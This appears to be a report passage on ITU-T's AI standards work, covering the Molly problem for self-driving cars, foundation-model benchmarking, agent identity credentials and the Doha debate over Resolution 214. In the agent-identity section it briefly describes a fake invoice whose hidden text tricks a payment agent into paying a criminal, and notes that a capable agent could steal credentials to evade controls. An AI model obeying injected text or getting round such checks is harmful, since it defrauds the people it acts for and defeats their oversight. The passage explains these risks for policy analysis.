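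The Global Initiative on Resilience to Natural Hazards through AI Solutions has since taken over from the focus group. The UN climate convention's secretariat and the Universal Postal Union have joined the original partners. ITU describes several projects under discussion there, most of them run by other organisations. One is SukhaRakshakAI, a tool that gives farmers and drought managers forecasts and local advice in several languages. Another is a three-dimensional model of Tongatapu, Tonga's main island, which the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs built from satellite images. Planners can use it to see which stretches of coast would flood as the sea rises. ITU explains what these tools are for but gives no test results, so it is hard to judge how well they work.

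Another goal of the initiative is to create a framework for assessing whether a country is ready to use AI in disaster management. In March 2026 ITU still listed this initiative and the health one under "pre-standardization".

ITU has more concrete results from a separate UN programme, Early Warnings for All. One of the programme's tools uses AI to map where people live without mobile coverage and so would not receive alerts on their phones. Maps exist for 33 countries, and ITU is training regulators in Somalia and Madagascar to use the tool. South Korea is paying for another project, due to begin in January 2026, to match AI tools to gaps in countries' warning systems and test those tools. ITU's development sector leads this work, so Onoe's bureau deserves little of the credit.

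### Autonomous driving and the Molly problem

AI for Good lists no UN partner for the group on autonomous and assisted driving, though the group intended its results for the UN forum responsible for the international conventions on road traffic. The group started in October 2019 and had largely finished its work by the end of 2022, before Onoe took office.

The group wanted to judge driving software by its behaviour on the road, much as human drivers must pass a practical test and can later lose their licence for driving badly. Manufacturers usually describe automated vehicles by their engineering processes and component specifications, such as the range of a sensor. That information is useful, but a car with excellent sensors can still drive too close to a cyclist. The group proposed a minimum standard of behaviour for the software, with continual monitoring after the vehicle goes on sale.

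Its best-known thought experiment is the Molly problem. A girl called Molly is crossing a road alone when a self-driving car with nobody inside hits her. There are no witnesses. Her family, the police and the manufacturer all need to know what happened, and only the car can supply an account. At a minimum, it should be able to report:

- when and where the collision happened, and whether the software was aware of it
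- whether and when it detected Molly, and whether and when it recognised her as a human being
- when it identified a risk of collision
- what it did to avoid her or reduce the harm, and when

The times matter as much as the answers. Suppose a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, or about 14 metres a second, can brake at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs about 14 metres to stop. It detects an object 42 metres away, recognises a child at 14 metres, starts to brake at 11 metres and hits Molly at about 22 kilometres an hour. A record of only the braking and the impact would make the reaction look quick, since the car braked a fifth of a second after it recognised her. The fuller record shows that the software took two seconds to recognise her after first detecting an object. Slowing down at any point in those two seconds would have avoided the collision or made it much less serious.

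Something similar happened in Arizona in 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road. US investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. They could establish this because the car had stored the data and they could obtain it. The Molly problem is partly a demand that investigators' ability to establish what happened should never depend on one company's choices.

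The group also wanted vehicles to record near misses, so that regulators could spot dangerous behaviour before it kills someone. It wrote technical reports on a common protocol for this safety data, including the difficult legal and ethical questions that constant monitoring raises. A car that records every near miss also films many passers-by. Another objection is technical. Some newer driving systems use one large neural network to turn camera images directly into steering and braking, and may have no separate step that labels an object as a child. Their makers would have to add one, or reconstruct an answer afterwards that might not reflect how the system decided.

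Regulators have meanwhile written binding rules of their own. UN Regulation 157, which governments adopted in 2020 for cars that keep themselves in lane, requires a recorder that stores events such as the system being switched on, a request for the driver to take over, and an emergency manoeuvre. These records help investigators work out whether the person or the software was driving, but they would not show when the car recognised Molly.

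### How far the three groups got

The health group came closest to producing official guidance, because WHO published two of its texts. Ministries can use them freely, but publication does not show that any regulator has applied them, and the trial audit shows only that the group's own members used them. No Recommendation from either the health or the disaster group appears in ITU's accounts of their work. The driving group's protocol seems to have remained a set of technical reports.

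Part of the explanation is who sits in the study groups. When Study Group 13 approves a design for networks, many of the companies involved could build it or buy it. Hospitals, flood forecasters and vehicle inspectors are much less represented at ITU-T, so even when a report on their work is good, another institution still has to be persuaded to take it up. The health group had WHO as a partner from the start, which probably explains why its advice spread more widely than the driving group's. But WHO's backing did not give the group the labelled patient data that the benchmarks needed.

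## How far the work reaches into AI safety and trustworthiness

"AI safety" covers problems of very different sizes. They include a diagnostic program missing a tumour and a shopping agent emptying somebody's bank account. Some researchers worry most about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, or about catastrophic misuse, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon. Standards bodies tend to prefer the term "trustworthiness", which covers properties such as reliability, security, transparency and safety. ITU-T's work in this area and Onoe's speeches deal almost entirely with the more ordinary problems.

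### The risks Onoe names

In his May 2024 speech, Onoe called for "safe and secure and trustworthy AI", according to Digital Watch's transcript, but he did not define these words. The only specific problem he raised was fake content. He said standards for checking the origin of a picture or recording were one of the top priorities.

At a governance event the same year, he explained how standards contribute to safety: policy and regulation set the rules, and technical standards supply "practical tools to uphold these rules", such as security controls, according to ITU's *AI Governance Day*. For example, a law might require hospitals to keep patient records private without explaining how. A standard can specify the encryption, the access rights and the log of who opened which file, so an inspector has something definite to check.

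This division of labour makes sense where engineers already know which controls work, as they do for encryption. Nobody yet has an equally dependable way to make an advanced model refuse every dangerous request, so a committee trying to standardize one would have little to specify.

In a July 2025 speech, Onoe mentioned "the momentum we are building on AI testing for trustworthy AI", according to Digital Watch, but did not say what the tests would check for. Philippe Metzger, who heads the IEC, was more specific at the 2024 governance event, listing functional safety, data quality, unwanted bias and human oversight among his organisation's subjects.

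In *Opening address at TSAG Meeting, 26 January 2026*, Onoe (2026) spoke to the advisory group that reviews ITU-T's strategy about consensus and industry engagement, but named no AI risk. His re-election platform doesn't include AI safety among its commitments either. His July article on the AI for Good summit is more concrete. He wrote that the world needs "solutions for trusted AI behaviour and identity" because agents increasingly work across platforms and borders. As support, he cited the figure that automated traffic now makes up more than half of all internet traffic. That figure includes ordinary bots such as search-engine crawlers, so it is weak evidence of how many AI agents there are.

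Much of the July article is about unequal access. Only 32 countries have data centres specialised for AI, 90 per cent of Africa's data is stored on other continents, and an estimated 2.2 billion people do not use the internet. Onoe seems to worry at least as much about people lacking access to AI as about the harm it does.

None of these statements mentions loss of control or catastrophic misuse, so "safe" in Onoe's speeches may not cover those risks. The director of a telecommunications standards office has no obvious duty to discuss them.

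### A benchmark for foundation models

Recommendation F.748.44 is ITU-T's most direct attempt to measure AI models themselves. ITU adopted it in March 2025, and its promoters call it the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, according to *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, like the language models behind chatbots. The recommendation addresses buyers' inability to compare developers' own test results, a problem that also troubled the health focus group.

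The standard's backers are now building a testing system based on it, which they describe as global public infrastructure. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed research institute, leads the effort. At the July 2026 summit, an international initiative was launched to develop the system jointly.

A shared benchmark makes scores comparable, but somebody still has to choose what to test and how much each part counts. Suppose hypothetical model A scores 90 on reasoning and 60 on refusing dangerous requests, while model B scores 75 and 80. If both tests count equally, B wins by 77.5 to 75. If reasoning counts three times as much, the same scores put A ahead by 82.5 to about 76. A buyer who saw only the totals would not know that the ranking depended on the weights. This is why Stokel-Walker argues that whoever writes the benchmarks decides what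 counts as safe, capable and trustworthy.

Stokel-Walker's account of the testing system mentions no pass mark, so a regulator or large customer that wants one will probably have to set it. If a regulator required a score of at least 70 for refusing dangerous requests, for example, model A could not be sold, however well it reasoned.

General benchmarks are also poorly suited to assessing the risk of catastrophic misuse. A model that answers advanced virology questions well ranks higher on them, but it may also be more useful to someone planning an attack. A test for this risk has to measure how much the model helps a person with bad intentions, and the people running it might not want to publish the questions.

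### Trust and identity for AI agents

Study Group 17, the security group, is writing standards on threats to AI agents, frameworks for trusting them and ways to manage their identities. ITU described these as "emerging" in March 2026. ITU has already standardized the digital certificates that let a browser check it has reached a bank's real website, and an agent's credential could work in much the same way. According to ITU, Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin said at the 2026 summit that agents now buy, sell and act for people, yet have no phone numbers, passports or ID numbers.

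The new Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI will report to Study Group 17. According to ITU (2026), the group should address agents that impersonate people or organisations and agents that take unauthorised actions across connected systems.

A payment example shows how far identity helps with each. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers up to 500 euros at a time and gives it a signed credential containing the company's name, the agent's identifier and the limit. When the agent requests a payment, the bank checks the signature, checks that the company has not withdrawn the credential, and compares the amount with the limit. The bank would reject a fraudster's program posing as the agent because it would fail the signature check, and would reject a 5,000 euro payment from the real agent because it exceeds the limit.

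If a fake invoice contains hidden text that tricks the real agent into sending 400 euros to a criminal, the payment passes every check, because the agent's identity is genuine and the amount is within its limit. The credential helps only afterwards, when the company can see which agent paid and withdraw its permission.

The focus group recognises this gap. ITU distinguishes identity (who is acting) from trustworthiness (whether that actor is reliable). The group's planned outputs include security criteria and benchmarks for assessing agents continuously, a vocabulary, reference designs and a standards roadmap. The criteria could one day become a pass mark, but the group's first meeting was not due until November 2026, in Paris, and Study Group 17 would then have to turn the results into a Recommendation.

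This is also where ITU-T's work comes closest to addressing loss of control. The group intends to preserve "meaningful human control" over tasks such as financial transactions and the running of critical infrastructure, and its co-chair Debora Comparin says it must establish how people will remain in control. Spending limits and credentials that an owner can revoke let people stop an agent, as long as the systems it uses check them. They would be much less effective against a capable agent that steals another's credential or finds a system that does not check. They also do not change what the agent is trying to do, which researchers who worry about losing control of advanced AI consider the harder part of the problem.

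### Robots and fake media

Embodied AI acts through a physical body, such as a warehouse robot, so its mistakes can injure people directly. Study Group 21 has a new standard on embodied AI systems, and the 2026 summit launched a focus group on the subject. But ITU lists the standard among the study group's multimedia applications, alongside image coding, and does not link it to any particular hazard or to a test that a robot must pass.

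The work on multimedia authenticity is aimed much more clearly at people passing off synthetic or altered material as genuine. ITU brought standards bodies together on the issue in 2024, with a workshop on watermarking. A year later, Onoe announced two papers written with ISO, IEC and others. One covers policy considerations, and AI for Good lists the other as *Technical Paper on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards*.

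Engineers have two main methods, provenance records and watermarks. A provenance record is a signed account, attached to a file, of which camera or program made the file and who edited it. If anyone changes the picture without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. However, a screenshot does not keep the record. A watermark is a faint pattern in the image or sound itself, so it can survive a screenshot, but a forger can choose a program that does not add one. The absence of a record or watermark therefore does not prove that a file is genuine or fake.

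A signature check gives a definite yes or no, which makes it the closest thing to a pass mark in this area. It establishes only the file's origin, so a genuine photograph of a flood in one country would pass even if it were posted with a caption about another. The papers set no obligations, and a forger would have no reason to follow them. They mainly help honest publishers and software makers agree on compatible methods, which fits Onoe's business-deal theory of standards well.

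### What ITU's members have authorised

ITU's authority to work on AI comes mainly from its member states, acting through the Plenipotentiary Conference, held every four years. In *Resolution 214* (2022), their text on AI, they instructed ITU to keep working on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies) within its mandate and core competencies. The Secretary-General is to concentrate on building networks that can support AI and on using AI to make networks more efficient. ITU should also continue to work with other UN agencies on uses of AI for sustainable development.

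The resolution does not mention safety or ethics. Its closest reference is to the "opportunities and challenges" of AI related to telecommunications. It also notes that other organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD and the joint committee of ISO and IEC, are already developing principles and standards for AI.

Machine learning in networks fits this mandate easily. Credentials for agents fit fairly well, since agents communicate over networks and ITU has long worked on digital identity. Benchmarking foundation models fits less well, because reaching a language model through the internet does not make it a telecommunications service. Supporters could still argue that benchmarking helps create the conditions for deploying AI, which the resolution encourages.

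The standards assembly went further in New Delhi in 2024 with Resolution 101, which gives the study groups their own mandate for AI standards. In July 2025, Onoe described it as a resolution on AI standards and capacity development and called it a "powerful statement" by the members. However, the assembly ranks below the Plenipotentiary Conference, so it cannot remove the limits in Resolution 214.

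Ethics enters more plainly in the Seoul Statement, which ITU, ISO and IEC launched on 2 December 2025 at the second International AI Standards Summit. India had hosted the first alongside the New Delhi assembly. About 270 people from 49 countries attended in Seoul, where one of the four themes was governance and risk management, according to ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026). In the statement, the three organisations commit themselves to:

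- take account of how AI affects people and society when they develop standards
- deepen their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other
- strengthen a community that includes many kinds of participant
- work with governments and companies on training

The statement's opening calls for a "safe, and secure digital future". None of the four commitments has a deadline or requires anyone to test a model. A study group could cite the statement to justify spending time on human rights, but a member who disagreed could ignore it.

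### The American proposal and the Doha conference

The United States wanted to narrow the scope of ITU's AI work at the Doha conference in November 2026. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, the US proposal for Resolution 214 would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics.

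The change of term is puzzling. Read literally, a resolution on superintelligence would no longer cover a program that forecasts the load on a mobile cell, the kind of AI ITU knows best. The new term may have been meant only as another label for the same technology.

The United States made a clearer case for changing a resolution than for the ban itself. In its main submission to the conference, the United States (2026) opposed any amendment to ITU's Constitution and Convention, which it said already offered "clarity, completeness, and flexibility". It argued that changes of policy or direction are easier to make by revising resolutions. The proposed ban was consistent with an American vote that February, when only the United States and Paraguay opposed the creation of a UN scientific panel on AI, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes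 'No'* (2026). ITU helps run the secretariat for that panel and for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

Anthony Rutkowski, the consultant who wrote the CircleID article, argued for keeping the resolution because, in his view, it represented a global consensus on ITU's activities and on the concerns that countries shared. Canada and the United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022) was one of the drafts combined in the final version, and European governments submitted another. The United States was therefore trying to undo a compromise it had helped write. Rutkowski described the five other proposals to amend the resolution, from African, Arab and European groups among others, as modest.

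The American side also has a reasonable argument. Resolution 214 was always about telecommunications, and a government that never agreed to an ethics programme at ITU might object to one developing through summits and statements. ITU already runs a training course on AI governance, which covers ethics and had participants from 33 countries at its 2025 launch. A clear rule could have kept the agency to telecommunications.

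The wording of the proposed ban, at least as CircleID summarises it, allows both a strict and a narrower reading. Onoe argues that standards supply the tools that uphold rules. If so, almost any security or safety standard "supports" regulation, and a strict reading would stop the part of ITU-T's work that does most for safety. Bilel Jamoussi, Onoe's deputy, made this problem harder to avoid in July 2026 when, according to Stokel-Walker, he presented standards as the most practical entry point for cooperation on AI governance. A narrower reading would end the training course but leave agent credentials alone.

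The conference closed on 27 November. ITU's *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* headlined the governments' "consensus on AI, digital resilience and lunar communications". Gibson (2026) writes in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that the decisions of the 179 participating states determine ITU's work programmes. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* lists AI standards for security and interoperability among the priorities and reports that 158 states signed the Final Acts.

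ITU posted the provisional Final Acts the same day, but only authorised users can open them, so outsiders cannot check whether any of the American wording survived. The published priorities do not settle the question, because security and interoperability are technical enough to be compatible with a ban on governance and ethics. They do suggest that work on agent identity and similar topics will continue. The other proposals were much milder, so the United States probably had to accept less than it asked for, but this is a guess until the text is public.

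### Who shapes the standards

If benchmarks are used to judge whether AI is trustworthy, it matters who writes them. Chinese institutions are prominent in this part of ITU-T's work. CAICT leads the evaluation system, and the embodied AI group has Chinese leadership and will hold its next meeting in Hangzhou. The agent identity group has more mixed backing, from Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales, and the French and Korean governments.

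Onoe's assurance in his foreword for ITU that "all participants' voices are heard" may well be true, but it doesn't cover anyone who doesn't take part, including many Western companies.

Arnaud Taddei, who chairs Study Group 17 and works for the American chipmaker Broadcom, blames those who stay away. According to Stokel-Walker, he complained at the 2026 summit that Western executives no longer know what ITU is, whereas his friends in China "have planned it, they have organized themselves". On this view, Chinese bodies have influence because they do the work, and others are free to join them. ITU's procedures largely support Taddei, because its focus groups are open and its approval rules gave any government that disliked F.748.44 a chance to object.

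But a delegate who objects to a draft has less influence than the editor who writes it. The editor's choice of tasks and definitions becomes the starting point, and a delegate who wants a different benchmark needs experts, evidence and time to replace it. A large company can send a team to Geneva and Hangzhou, while a small country or a charity may have one person covering every subject, or nobody. Being free to take part therefore helps them much less than it helps Broadcom or the United States.

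Civil society has a separate complaint about ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission, whose more than 40 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Sonia Livingstone, a child safety researcher at the London School of Economics, signed an open letter protesting that the commission had no members from civil society or academia. She argues that organisations working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from those harmed by AI. The commission writes no standards, so the complaint does not directly contradict Onoe, but it does show that an agency can run an open standards process and still leave those organisations out when it chooses whom to consult.

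The Chinese role is not evidence that the standards are bad. A test's usefulness to buyers depends on its quality, whether it comes from CAICT or from California. Laboratories outside China can guard against flawed tests by running them on the same models, publishing the results and proposing changes where the tests are misleading. The joint initiative launched in July could allow this if enough institutions outside China choose to take part.
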